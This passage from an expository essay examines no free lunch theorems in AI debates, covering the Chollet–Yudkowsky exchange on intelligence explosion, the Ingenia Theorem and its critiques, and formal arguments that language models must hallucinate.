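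Weather forecasting is an example on the other side, because the leading system in this field is a specialist. In November 2026, the news agency AFP reported in *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* that a Google DeepMind model's three-day hurricane forecasts were as good, on average, as earlier models' two-day forecasts. In September 2026, the meteorologist Michael Lowry reported in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* that the model had so far that season predicted the paths of storms more accurately than the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts, by as much as 30% at five days. These comparisons are with other weather models and human forecasters, so they don't measure how far behind a general-purpose language model would be.

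One possible explanation is that mathematics and programming have much more in common with each other than either has with forecasting hurricanes. Both involve long chains of logical steps, and people have written down a great deal of both. A weather model has to learn how wind, temperature and pressure change together across the globe, and skill with language is little help with that. If this explanation is right, breadth is a small disadvantage where tasks share structure and a larger one where they don't. A few examples can't establish that, but it is what one would expect from the energy argument after accounting for shared structure.

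A general model can also use a specialised one as a tool, which makes the choice between them less stark. An assistant could run a hurricane model, compare its output with other forecasts and explain the result to a city's emergency planners. Goldfeder and colleagues themselves recommend combining specialists where necessary, with engineers designing how they work together. LeCun might call the assistant and hurricane model a team of specialists, and Hassabis might call them a general system, but the label would not change the accuracy of the forecasts.

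## The claim that AI cannot improve itself explosively

In the 1960s the statistician I. J. Good argued that a sufficiently advanced machine could design a smarter one, which could design a smarter one still, until machines far exceeded human intelligence. He called this an intelligence explosion. François Chollet, the creator of the deep learning library Keras, argued against the idea in a 2017 essay, *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* (the title originally had "impossibility" instead of "implausibility"). The essay relies partly on the claim from the previous section that there is no general intelligence, and cites the no free lunch theorem as proof of that claim.

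### Chollet's argument

In Chollet's statement of the theorem, no problem-solving algorithm can beat random chance across all possible problems. He infers that intelligence makes sense only in relation to a specific problem. An octopus is specialised in being an octopus and a human in being human, and he doubts that a newborn human brain in an octopus's body would survive for more than a few days. If intelligence depends on a body, an upbringing and an environment, engineers can't increase it indefinitely by tuning the brain alone. Chollet compares this to speeding up the conveyor belt in a factory, which doesn't raise output if the rest of the line stays the same.

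The theorem can support only the first step, where it proves too much. If intelligence were measured by performance averaged over all possible problems, no system could be more intelligent than any other. Humans would be no smarter than chimpanzees, and slow improvement would be ruled out along with explosive improvement.

Even if all intelligence is specialised, an AI could specialise in designing AI, and nothing in the theorem prevents such a system from improving itself quickly. The search version would be relevant if a design's performance were unrelated to that of similar designs, but then it would be pointless to modify designs that already work, which is how engineers mostly make progress.

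Chollet's other arguments don't depend on the theorem. He thinks our surroundings, rather than our brains, currently limit us. He notes that people with exceptionally high IQs rarely gain exceptional power, and that a gifted person 10,000 years ago had few words and no books to work with. He also argues that no individual can build an AI that surpasses humans. Only a civilisation of billions of people, with their libraries and computers, could do that, and he expects a single AI to be no more able to design its own successor than a single person is.

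Chollet then points to systems that already improve themselves, such as robots that help to build better robots and investors who reinvest their profits. In his view such systems never improve explosively, because some other part of the process fails to keep up or rivals counteract the gains. Science, his main example, constantly produces better tools for doing science, yet he judges that physics advanced no further between 1950 and 2000 than between 1900 and 1950.

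### Yudkowsky's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), answered the essay passage by passage in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). He grants that humans would fail in a universe whose future had no describable relation to its past, but argues that we don't live in such a universe and that an AI only has to do well in ours. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson had already complained about the essay on similar grounds, calling the theorem a trivial statement about random instances of a problem.

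Yudkowsky illustrates the point with coin tosses. One predictor always gives heads a probability of 73%. Another uses Laplace's rule of succession, which after M heads and N tails gives heads a probability of (M + 1)/(M + N + 2). The second is more general, because it can adapt to any bias in the coin.

We can calculate how much this generality adds to a predictor's loss. As in the section on specialised models, the loss on each toss is log₂(1/p) bits, where p is the probability that the predictor gave to the actual outcome. The table shows the total loss over 1,000 tosses.

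| Heads in 1,000 tosses | Always 73% heads | Laplace's rule | Always 50% heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 730 | 841 | 846 | 1,000 |
| 70 | 1,789 | 372 | 1,000 |
| 500 | 1,172 | 1,005 | 1,000 |

Laplace's rule does only 5 bits worse than the specialist when the specialist's assumption is exactly right, and more than 1,400 bits better when the coin has a different bias. On the patternless sequences that dominate the uniform prior, it does slightly worse than a predictor that ignores the data, as the averaged version requires, but again by only about 5 bits. Yudkowsky adds that humans are more general than Laplace's rule, since they also notice patterns such as strict alternation, and that Solomonoff induction is more general than humans. He sees no theorem that sets a limit just above the human level.

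This refutes Chollet's use of the theorem, but his other arguments need separate answers, and Yudkowsky's answers to them vary in strength. His point about exceptional people is convincing. Human brains are all roughly the same size and built to the same plan, so the limited power of the cleverest humans is poor evidence about a machine with a very different design.

He replies that a proof that a learner needs *some* experience doesn't show that it needs a lot. His example is AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned Go in three days by playing against itself and surpassed everything humans had learned about the game. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a program that knows the rules of Go can compute the result of any move at once and play millions of games inside a computer, whereas a system that has to grow cells or train a large new model must wait for the result.

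Yudkowsky does consider this kind of delay. He imagines AI researchers whose brains run 1,000 times faster while their computers stay the same, and guesses that progress might speed up by a factor of 50. We can see what the guess assumes. If thinking takes up a share p of the time that research needs, and the rest can't be accelerated, the overall speed-up is

1 / ((1 − p) + p/1,000).

For the speed-up to be 50, thinking has to take up about 98% of the time. If it takes up 90%, the speed-up is about 10, and if it takes up half, the speed-up is less than 2. Yudkowsky expects the researchers to choose smaller experiments that finish sooner, which would raise the share of time spent thinking. Even so, the disagreement with Chollet about bottlenecks is largely about the size of that share, and neither a no free lunch theorem nor a thought experiment can determine it.

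Yudkowsky answers Chollet's claim that self-improving systems never grow exponentially by pointing to the world economy, which has grown exponentially even though any of its many inputs could have held it back. This refutes the claim as written. However, an economy that grows by 3% a year takes 23 years to double, and its growth comes from the whole of civilisation, which is how Chollet expects AI to improve. Yudkowsky also broadly agrees that science has recently made only linear progress. He blames bureaucracy, which he doesn't expect to hinder a unified AI, but he gives little evidence for that.

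In *On the impossibility of intelligence explosion* (2017), the computer scientist Boaz Barak takes a position between the two. Barak agrees with Chollet that intelligence alone has rarely made individuals powerful, but thinks that scientific progress has been accelerating, because physics helps us build computers and computers help us do physics. Barak expects the acceleration to continue through better tools rather than simulated geniuses.

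Chollet restated the point about generality more carefully in his 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*. He acknowledges that the theorem assumes a uniform distribution over problems, which doesn't describe the tasks that matter in our universe. He still claims that human intelligence has a limited scope, but supports this with evidence rather than the theorem. For example, people are good at finding a short route through a set of points but much worse at finding a long one. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills within some range of tasks, given its built-in knowledge and experience. Here he concedes what Yudkowsky had asked for. His definition also allows for an AI that is far more efficient than humans over the same range, so it provides no argument against explosive self-improvement.

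### Free lunches when players train against each other

AlphaGo Zero learned by self-play, and in this setting the search version of the theorem can fail even when all problems count equally. Wolpert and Macready, in *Coevolutionary Free Lunches* (2005), study training that ends with the choice of a champion, which then faces an opponent. They score the champion by its worst possible result against any opposing strategy, where a strategy is a complete plan for the game. The original theorem covers only performance measures that depend on the values found during the search, but the champion's score also depends on games that were not played in training.

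A small example shows the difference. A player has two strategies, A and B, and the opponent has two replies, 1 and 2. Each of the four pairings is either a win or a loss for the player, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible games. A strategy is safe if it wins against both replies. The player may try two pairings in training and wants to choose a safe strategy.

- The thorough method tries A against both replies. It keeps A if A wins twice and otherwise chooses B.
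- The broad method tries A and B against reply 1 and chooses one that won. If the results are the same, it chooses A.

Seven of the 16 games contain a safe strategy. The thorough method finds one in all seven, because if A is not safe, only B can be. The broad method succeeds in six of them and fails in the game where B wins against both replies and A wins only against reply 1. The thorough method is therefore better than the broad one in one game and no worse in the other 15. A player who picks A without any training has a safe strategy in four games.

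The original theorem still applies to the training results. Under either method, each sequence of results, including two wins, occurs in four of the 16 games. But two wins under the thorough method prove that A is safe, while two wins under the broad method leave each strategy with a 1/2 probability of being safe.

Wolpert and Macready calculate the advantage for larger games, with payoffs spread evenly between 0 and 1. Under their formulas, a champion chosen without training has an expected worst-case payoff of 0.091 when there are ten strategies, ten replies and ten training games. The broad method raises this to 0.100 and the thorough method to 0.123. In these larger games, the thorough method is better on average, and it does at least as well as the broad one in roughly 62% to 74% of cases, depending on the size of the game.

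In the small example, the thorough method has no advantage if the opponent replies at random, because the champions of both methods then win with an average probability of 5/8. A sensible rule for choosing the champion can still beat a perverse one. Wolpert and Macready compare the best and worst choices after one particular set of training results, and find the same gap whether the opponent knows all the payoffs or only a quarter of them. *A No-free-lunch Framework for Coevolution* (Service and Tauritz, 2008) left open which kinds of coevolution allow free lunches, and proposed classifying methods by the type of solution they seek.

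None of this explains AlphaGo Zero's success. Go allows so many opposing strategies that no program could test even one strategy against all of them. If all payoff functions were equally likely, beating a million opponents would reveal nothing about the next one. AlphaGo Zero could generalise because similar positions in Go often call for similar moves, and its network had an inductive bias that suited this structure.

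The result also gives little support to an intelligence explosion. The thorough method produces a better player, but that player is no better at training its successor. The result does refute the claim that no method of improvement can have an advantage without knowledge of the problem, because in self-play, knowing how the champion will be judged can be enough.

Wolpert and Macready conclude that the theorem still holds in biology, where there is usually no champion. William Dembski, an advocate of intelligent design, had already used the theorem against natural selection in his 2002 book *No Free Lunch*. Blind search among DNA sequences would almost never find a complex organism, and by the theorem no other search method does better on average, so Dembski concluded that evolution could succeed only if a designer had matched it to its task. Wolpert's 2002 review of the book called the argument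 too imprecise to be judged right or wrong, and objected that species change one another's fitness, a situation the original theorem doesn't cover. His later paper with Macready weakens the second objection. Häggström (2005), in *Intelligent Design and the NFL Theorems*, makes a better one, which he credits to Richard Wein. If all fitness functions were equally likely, knowing the fitness of one DNA sequence wouldn't help predict the fitness of similar sequences. Changing a single letter of a healthy genome would then be as deadly as replacing the whole genome with random letters, and at the human mutation rate we would all be dead. Real genomes that differ slightly usually have similar fitness, which allows selection to work in small steps. No designer is needed to explain this, because similar causes often have similar effects.

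### Returns on AI research

Yudkowsky had proposed a more useful way to approach self-improvement in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), before he replied to Chollet. He argued that the key issue is the return on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much further an AI improves by applying its improved abilities to AI design. Suppose an AI's first redesign of itself adds 10 points on some scale of ability. If each later redesign adds 80% as much as the one before, the total gain never exceeds 50 points. If each adds 110% as much, the gain passes 570 points after 20 redesigns and keeps accelerating. The time each redesign takes also matters. Both the return and the time depend on what AI research is like, so only evidence about that research can settle them.

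How fast an AI can improve itself depends heavily on how much time and computation it needs to test its ideas. If it can try every proposal on a small model overnight, it hardly needs to judge in advance which ones are promising. But when a single test means training a frontier model, somebody has to pick the few ideas worth trying, and poor judgement becomes a bottleneck of the kind Chollet described. Success with small models therefore wouldn't establish how fast the largest ones could improve themselves. AI's recent successes in mathematics and software verification, described in the previous section, may also be a favourable case, since checking an answer or a proof usually takes much less computation than training a large model.

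The theorem still plays a modest role in this debate. Wolpert considers a machine that records how well various search methods do on real problems and uses the record to choose the next method. An AI that improves itself by testing its own redesigns would do much the same. Such a machine is itself a learner, and its record can't justify its choices on new kinds of problems without a further assumption, as Ebtekar and colleagues showed for past success in general. A self-improving AI could therefore become very good at the tasks it tests itself on and still choose redesigns that fail elsewhere. Human researchers run the same risk when they rely on benchmarks, but they have still made AI better.

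## The claim that human-level AI cannot be learned from data

The debate about self-improvement assumes that engineers can build an AI at roughly the human level. *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) offers a mathematical proof that machine learning can't produce one in any realistic amount of time. The paper accepts that human thought is a kind of computation, so a machine could have it in principle, but denies that anyone could find the right program by learning from human behaviour. The proof doesn't rest on a no free lunch theorem, but it needs a very similar assumption, that the target can be anything.

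### The learning problem

An imaginary engineer called Dr. Ingenia wants a program that behaves like a human. She can draw examples from a distribution D, each consisting of a situation and something a human did in it. A situation s is a string of n bits and a behaviour is a string of m bits. B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the set of those that a human might display in situation s. With a probability of at least δ(n), the engineer has to find a program A, no longer than K bits, for which

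Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n).

The fraction |B_s|/|B| is the chance that a random behaviour is human-like. For example, there are eight possible three-bit behaviours, so if two are human-like in every situation, the chance level is 1/4. The required advantage ε(n) and δ(n) can both be tiny, as long as neither shrinks faster than some fixed power of 1/n. An advantage of 1/n² is enough, which is one in 10,000 for 100-bit situations.

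Van Rooij and colleagues also make the rest of the problem easy. They assume that the data contain no errors or sampling bias, that the engineer may use any present or future method, and that a good enough program certainly exists. Real engineers have none of these advantages, so if the idealised problem is intractable, the real one must be too. This reasoning is sound if the idealised problem is an easier version of the real one.

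### The proof

"Intractable" here means that no method solves the problem in polynomial time, that is, in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the input's size. To prove this, van Rooij and colleagues show that a fast learning method would also solve a problem they call Perfect-vs-Chance, which is known to be hard. The task is to decide which of two cases holds, given n-bit inputs with one-bit labels, a number k, and a promise that one of the cases does hold. Either some fast program of at most k bits predicts every label, or no program of that size, however slow, does more than negligibly better than coin tossing.

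Suppose the engineer had a fast learning method. We could give it the labelled inputs as situations and behaviours, and set K = k. We would test the resulting program on fresh examples, repeat the procedure many times and keep the best program. If that program clearly beats chance, a perfect program must exist, because the promise excludes anything in between. If it doesn't, there is almost certainly no perfect program, because the method would otherwise have found one that beats chance. All of this takes polynomial time, so a fast learning method would make Perfect-vs-Chance easy. Because that problem is hard, no such method can exist. The paper calls this result the Ingenia Theorem.

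The hardness of Perfect-vs-Chance comes from Hirahara (2022), *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP*. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would yield fast methods for every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly, such as very large Sudoku puzzles. Whether all those problems have fast methods is the P versus NP question, which was still open in late November 2026, when Basu and Sabin (2026) reported in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous* that most computer scientists believe the answer is no. The Ingenia Theorem depends on this belief, but so does much of computer science, and there are stronger objections to the theorem.

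Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI built in the next few decades will be a "decoy" that looks human-like in casual tests but is wrong in exponentially many situations. They say the same of AI that reproduces only a substantial part of cognition, such as language, reasoning or perception. They argue that building the parts separately wouldn't help, because engineers who could also assemble them quickly would have a fast solution to the whole problem. The Dutch trade magazine Computable wrote that there would never be enough computing power for human-level AI based on machine learning.

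NP-hardness alone doesn't show that a problem takes "astronomical" time, which needs a separate argument. It rules out polynomial time (if P and NP differ) but doesn't determine how much more time a problem needs. To fill this gap, researchers often used the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture that one standard NP-hard problem, 3-SAT, takes exponential time. Popular AI (2026) reports in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science* that in October 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its AI systems had disproved the conjecture, and published the argument with a version for the proof checker Lean. The result doesn't make 3-SAT easy, and the time required may still be far beyond what is practical.

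### One letter for two distributions

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable*, found a more basic problem. D stands for human behaviour when the criticised paper introduces the engineer's task, but in the reduction it is whatever distribution Perfect-vs-Chance supplies. A method that learns well from human behaviour might fail on such data. It then wouldn't solve Perfect-vs-Chance, so its existence wouldn't contradict the intractability of that problem.

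One could avoid this by requiring the method to work for every distribution, as the paper's appendix does. The proof is then valid, but the engineer's task becomes learning an arbitrary function from examples, and computer scientists have known since the 1980s that some functions can't be learned quickly. An engineer who wants to imitate humans doesn't need a method that powerful. The idealised problem is then harder than the real one in this respect, so proving that it can't be solved quickly no longer shows that the real one can't be.

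Most possible distributions do not fit human behaviour. Guerzhoy gives the example of chess, where people's moves have to follow the rules. There are 64 × 63 = 4,032 ways to choose a square to move from and another to move to, but in a typical position only 30 or 40 of them are legal moves. A system that has learned only the rules can therefore discard about 99% of the options. Natural images are also highly structured.

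Guerzhoy also points out that replacing "AGI" in the proof with "image recognition in ImageNet", a large collection of labelled photographs, wouldn't change the mathematics. The proof would then show that learning to classify these photographs is intractable, yet neural networks have done it well since 2012. A defender could correctly answer that the theorem is about what happens as situations get longer, whereas ImageNet has a fixed size. But human situations don't get longer without limit either. If the theorem applies only in the limit, it doesn't predict how well a machine can do at the lengths people deal with.

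If the theorem does apply at those lengths, its low bar is a problem for it. Suppose a reply in a conversation has 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters, and a human might give any of 2²⁰⁰ different replies. Random bits then form a human-like reply with a probability of 2⁻⁸⁰⁰. A chatbot that replies acceptably to one question in a hundred beats chance by a percentage point, and current general-purpose models do far better than that. Van Rooij and colleagues maintain that existing systems fail to clear even this low bar, and cite tests in which language models handle less common aspects of language differently from people. Such tests are good evidence that the models are not human-like in every respect, but they don't show that the models perform at chance level.

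### An easy rule and a hard one

Whether a fast method can learn a function depends heavily on the kind of function. Suppose each input has 100 yes-or-no features, all combinations are equally likely, and some features are on a hidden list. A *parity function* labels an input 1 if an odd number of the listed features are "yes", and 0 otherwise.

This is easy to learn if the labels have no errors. Each example gives one equation about which features are on the list, and slightly more than 100 examples are usually enough to solve the equations by Gaussian elimination.

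Now suppose that 10% of the labels are wrong. The equations contradict one another, and elimination spreads each error to many others. The true list disagrees with about 10% of the labels and every other list with about 50%, so 500 examples are still almost certainly enough to identify it. But there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible lists, and a computer that checked a billion billion of them per second would need about 40,000 years. The learner can't approach the answer gradually either, because any two different parity functions agree on exactly half of all inputs, so a list that is right about 99 of the 100 features predicts no better than chance. Faster methods exist, but computer scientists think that none runs in polynomial time.

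Suppose the label is instead decided by a majority vote, so that it is 1 if most of the 25 features on the hidden list are "yes". Again, 10% of the labels are wrong. Each listed feature now agrees with the label in 56.4% of cases on average, while the others agree in 50%. With 10,000 examples, the typical random error in these figures is half a percentage point, so a learner can find the list by counting agreements for each feature separately. That takes a million comparisons, which a laptop does in a fraction of a second.

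Both rules depend on a hidden list and are quick to compute once the list is known, and their labels are equally noisy. The vote is easy to learn because each feature provides a little evidence by itself. Much of human behaviour seems more like the vote. For example, a single word in a question already gives some evidence about the likely answer.

The parity example also shows where the difficulty in the Ingenia Theorem comes from. When a perfect program exists in Hirahara's construction, it computes a parity function without noise. As he notes, Gaussian elimination easily finds a rule that fits the data. The hard part is deciding whether a *small* program can express that rule. A list of which of n features the rule uses fits into n bits, plus a fixed amount for the instructions, so even for situations a million bits long, a program of about 125 kilobytes is enough. An engineer with that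 much memory could learn these rules quickly, but her success wouldn't show whether a smaller program exists, and the reduction depends on that answer. Van Rooij and colleagues present the size limit K as the engineer's available computer memory and say that she can always buy more, but in these cases buying more would solve her problem.

A defender of the theorem can drop the size limit and use cryptography instead. A *pseudorandom function* is a fast program whose outputs no fast test can distinguish from random ones. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness* (2025) points out that, by definition, no polynomial-time learner can learn such a function. In its strongest form, then, the argument is that even if human thought is quick to run, it may not be possible to reconstruct it quickly from behaviour. But a proof along these lines would still have to show that human behaviour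 resembles a pseudorandom function in the relevant way.

### Worst cases, average cases and a single case

Hirahara's theorem is a worst-case result. If P and NP differ, every fast method fails on some distribution, but that distribution can be artificial and can differ from method to method. The existence version of the no free lunch theorem has the same form, but there the learner fails because it has too little data, however fast it computes. In noisy parity, the learner has enough data but too little time.

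The averaged version is about an average dominated by patternless target functions, not a worst case. Computer scientists also study *average-case* hardness, where the problems come from a specified random source and every fast method fails on a large share of them. This is closer to what an engineer wants to know, but it is harder to prove. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness* describes statistical problems as average-case by nature, which makes it difficult to derive their hardness from worst-case assumptions such as P ≠ NP.

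These results reveal little about any particular distribution. Programs often solve NP-hard problems that arise in practice. *AI and Intro Theory* (2025), a post on Computational Complexity, a blog by two theoretical computer scientists, notes that good tools now exist for many practical cases of route planning and logical satisfiability. It treats a proof of hardness as a reason to try other approaches rather than give up.

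A theorem that *no* fast method can learn human behaviour also has to be about a family of possible behaviours, broad enough that no single program fits them all. For a single fixed target, some fast method always succeeds, namely the one that ignores the data and prints the right program. Nobody knows how to write this method for human behaviour, but van Rooij and colleagues grant that the right program exists, so the method exists too. Anyone who wants to prove the theorem must therefore first specify the family.

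In July 2026, a Russian news site published *У ИИ действительно нет пределов* (Antipov, 2026), which reports on a more recent proof that certain tasks cannot be learned from any amount of data. The proof comes from *Adversarial dynamical systems characterize when data-driven learning succeeds or fails* (2024), which studies programs that learn from observations how a system such as an ocean current changes over time. These programs look for a description in which complicated motion follows a simple linear rule. The researchers constructed systems for which no algorithm is guaranteed to find important features of this description, even with infinite data. An algorithm that makes random choices converges on the right answer with a probability of at most 50%.

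Unlike the Ingenia Theorem, this result holds however much computing time the learner has. But the paper states that the result concerns classes of systems, and that one can sometimes design an algorithm for a single known system. The paper's aim is to find the weakest assumptions under which learning works reliably across a class. The result therefore does not support the claim about human-level AI unless someone shows that human behaviour belongs to one of the unlearnable classes.

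### What a repaired proof would need

Guerzhoy thinks a repair is conceivable under two conditions, one of which is a precise definition of "human-like". A mathematical reduction has to turn each case of a hard problem into a case of learning from humans, and nobody can check this while D is described only in words.

A proof would also have to account for inductive bias, a learner's preference for some functions over others. Some structured functions are easy to learn with a suitable bias, even if a blind search would take forever, so the proof would have to show that no usable bias suits human behaviour. Guerzhoy admits that we may never discover a good bias for this purpose. He also agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved human-level AI to be inevitable. They are right that such a claim would need a method that is certain to work in a realistic time, but the lack of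 a proof that engineers will succeed doesn't show that they can't.

The most promising way to repair the argument is to find something in human behaviour that is hard to learn. People can follow algorithms, including ones for encryption, so data on their behaviour may contain problems as hard as noisy parity. Guerzhoy raises two doubts. First, human working memory is small, so people do long calculations on paper, and what they write down can make learning much easier. Someone who works out a parity might note the running result after each listed feature. Each entry then depends only on the previous entry and one more feature, so a learner given the notes can find the features one at a time. Second, if the notes are left out, the problem may be hard but no longer interesting. For example, neither a learner nor another human can predict messages that a person encrypts with a secret random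 key.

He also doubts that people carry out arbitrary algorithms. They may carry out only known ones and close variants. If the training data contains a program for each of these, the learner doesn't have to work that program out from inputs and outputs.

*Computational complexity for hype immunity* (van Rooij, September 2026) restates the framework behind the argument. Assuming that cognition is computation, van Rooij places cognitive functions among the tractable functions, which are a subset of the computable ones. This claim is about how hard a mind is to run, so it leaves open how hard one is to learn from examples. She also explains a more lenient standard, *fixed-parameter tractability*, which allows the running time to grow exponentially in some quantity k that stays small, as long as it grows only polynomially in the input size n. For k = 20 and n = 1,000, a method that takes 2ᵏ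 × n² steps needs about a trillion, which is manageable, whereas 2ⁿ steps would be infeasible.

This standard could make the disagreement precise. Many problems that are NP-hard in general become feasible when some feature of the input is small, and the structure that Guerzhoy sees in human behaviour might include such features. The two sides disagree about whether learning from humans is as hard as learning from an arbitrary source. Van Rooij and colleagues need it to be as hard for their conclusion to follow, and the Ingenia Theorem assumes that it is by letting D be anything.

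## The claim that language models must hallucinate

A language model hallucinates when it produces a plausible but false statement, such as an invented birthday or court case. Several papers argue that this is inevitable. *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (Xu, 2025) appeals directly to a no free lunch theorem, while others rely on computability theory or statistics.

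### The open-world argument

Xu treats a language model as a function from prompts to answers, fitted to a finite set of samples. The model produces an answer by repeatedly taking the text so far and returning the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Most prompts are not among the samples, so the model has to generalise to them.

Xu counts two kinds of error as hallucination. A model that contradicts its own training data has memorised falsely, and more training can correct this. A model that wrongly answers a question the data didn't cover has generalised falsely, which Xu considers inevitable. Many functions fit the same samples, and an answer that looks like a hallucination may turn out to be a fact. Xu argues from the no free lunch theorem that we can't call one of these functions better than another without an assumption about future questions.

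The usual assumption is that future questions resemble the training data. Xu replaces it with the Open World assumption, that an intelligent system must cope with unbounded space, time and tasks, so its experience may not apply to what it meets later. Xu illustrates this with Bertrand Russell's turkey, which is fed at the same hour every day, expects this to continue, and is then slaughtered.

Xu cites Wolpert and Macready's search version of the theorem, which compares how well methods do on points they have evaluated. The averaged version would fit better, since it covers predictions about unseen inputs, but it needs a uniform prior or something with the same symmetry, which the Open World assumption doesn't provide. Under a uniform prior, a model that had seen a million correct sums would do no better than chance on the next one. Xu explicitly rejects such a world, because no agent could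 adapt to it. The Open World assumption only denies that past patterns are *guaranteed* to continue. It assigns no probabilities, so it doesn't imply anything about how often a model will be wrong.

In the argument, it removes the premise that people normally use to prove that errors will be rare. But the lack of such a proof doesn't prove that errors will occur, and Xu offers no formal proof of this step. One could fill the gap by assuming that the chance of error on a new question never falls below some fixed value. If that value is one in a million and errors are independent, a model that answers ten million questions has at least a 99.995% chance of making at least one mistake. Hallucination is then practically certain in the long run, but it may be so rare that it would hardly bother anyone.

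### The computability proof

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, had reached a similar conclusion by a different argument. (The first author is a different Xu.) They assume that every question has exactly one correct answer, given by a computable function f, and count any other output as a hallucination. They consider a class of models that a program can list, at every stage of their training, as model 0, model 1 and so on, and number all possible questions in the same way. They then choose f so that the correct answer to question i differs from every answer that models 0 to i give. Model 5, for example, is wrong about question 5 and every question after it. Each model on the list is likewise wrong about the question with its own number and all later ones, so it hallucinates on infinitely many questions.

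This argument resembles Putnam's, from the section on specialised models. It needs no prior, but the function f is built to contradict the models and may not resemble anything people ask about. Xu and colleagues also prove that for any collection of computable functions that a program can list, there is a model that learns each of them from finitely many examples and then never hallucinates. The impossibility result therefore depends on allowing the truth to be any computable function. They add that the impossibility result doesn't apply to models that consult databases or other external sources, since these receive information about f beyond the training examples.

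Errors can be infinite in number and still be extremely rare. If we draw the number 1 with probability 1/2, the number 2 with probability 1/4 and so on, there are infinitely many numbers above 20, but the chance of drawing one is about one in a million. Suzuki, He and colleagues use this fact to answer the computability proof in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025). They show that a program which merely memorises questions and answers can make the probability of hallucination as small as one likes, whatever the correct answers are, if it has enough correct training data and later questions come from the same distribution.

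The training data needed can be absurdly large. With 26 letters and a space, there are about 4 × 10²⁸ strings of 20 characters, and the data has to include nearly all of the likely ones. Suzuki and colleagues use the existence version of the theorem to show that no cleverer method avoids this problem in general. With too little data, every training method has an expected hallucination rate of about 1/2 for some set of correct answers and some distribution of questions. The textbook bound is 1/4 because it allows only two labels, whereas a guess among a great many possible answers is almost always wrong. They conclude that a theory of why language models succeed must make assumptions about natural language, which is a sound use of the theorem. They don't present the result as a forecast for real models.

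Xu accepts their positive result for a closed world but denies that later questions come from the same distribution. This is a real limitation, but if, say, 3% of the questions are of a kind that training didn't prepare the model for, they can add at most three percentage points to its error rate. The actual share has to be measured.

### The statistical argument

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, derives a lower bound on the rate of error. It builds on *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), by Kalai and Santosh Vempala. The 2025 bound applies to base models, which have been through only the first stage of training, where a model learns to imitate a large body of text. Developers then train the base model further to make it a useful assistant.

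Suppose a model's training text states many people's birthdays, and 20% of these statements are about people whose birthday appears only once. A rule that goes back to Alan Turing implies that about 20% of further statements from the same source would be about people whose birthday the model has never seen. A model that imitates the text will therefore state such birthdays about 20% of the time. It has nothing to base them on, so 364 out of 365 of them will be wrong.

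In general, let s be the share of the N training examples that are about facts appearing only once, and let w be the number of possible wrong answers to each question. With a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ s − 2/w − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability in the model and in the text of all responses to which the model gives more than a certain probability. For s = 20%, w = 364, N = 100 million and δ = 0, the error rate is at least 18%.

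This argument does use a uniform prior. Kalai and colleagues assume that each correct answer is drawn independently, with all possible answers equally likely. They assume this only about facts without a pattern, whereas the averaged version assumes it about everything. The assumption is nearly true for birthdays but plainly false for sums, and the bound doesn't apply to sums.

Kalai and colleagues nevertheless hold that hallucinations are "inevitable only for base models". They describe a program that never hallucinates because it answers only with a calculator and a database of questions and answers, and otherwise outputs "I don't know". This is consistent with their bound because the program is badly calibrated. It abstains on questions that the training text answers. A base model's errors result from imitating that text, and developers can later train it to do something else.

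Kalai and colleagues blame the persistence of hallucinations partly on benchmarks. Most give one point for a correct answer and none for either a wrong answer or an abstention, so guessing never lowers a model's score. They propose telling the model a confidence threshold t and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. For t = 0.9, the penalty is 9 points. A model that is 95% sure can expect 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5 points from answering, but one that is 80% sure can expect 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 and should abstain.

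### Answering only what the data settle

The oatmeal example shows what a learner can achieve by abstaining. Each bowl is hot or cold, dark or pale, and sweet-smelling or plain-smelling. Suppose again that taste depends on at most one of these features, which leaves eight possible rules. The learner answers only if all the rules that fit its data predict the same taste, and otherwise abstains.

The training data contain a hot, dark, sweet-smelling bowl that is tasty and a hot, pale, plain-smelling one that is not. Two rules fit: the tasty bowls are the dark ones, or they are the sweet-smelling ones. Both rules imply that a cold, dark, sweet-smelling bowl is tasty and that a cold, pale, plain-smelling one isn't. The learner answers correctly about these two unseen bowls and the two it has seen, and abstains on the other four. If it then learns that a hot, dark, plain-smelling bowl is tasty,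 only the colour rule still fits, and the learner can answer for all eight bowls.

Without the assumption about features, the learner can't infer anything from the data about a bowl it hasn't seen. It still makes no errors, but after seeing three bowls it can answer only about those three.

Whether a theorem allows such a learner depends on how the theorem scores an abstention.

| Result | What the truth can be | Can a learner avoid errors by abstaining? |
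|---|---|---|
| Averaged version | Any target function, all equally likely | Yes, if abstentions don't count as errors |
| Existence version | Any labelling | Yes, on the same condition |
| Xu and colleagues | Any computable function | Not under their formal definition, though they grant that a model which never answers beyond its training data never hallucinates |
| Suzuki and colleagues' lower bound | Any function | Only if "I don't know" is an acceptable answer |
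| Kalai and colleagues' bound | Patternless facts | Yes, but the model is no longer calibrated |

If an abstention counts as half an error, the averaged version still gives a tie, because a guess between two equally likely labels is wrong half the time.

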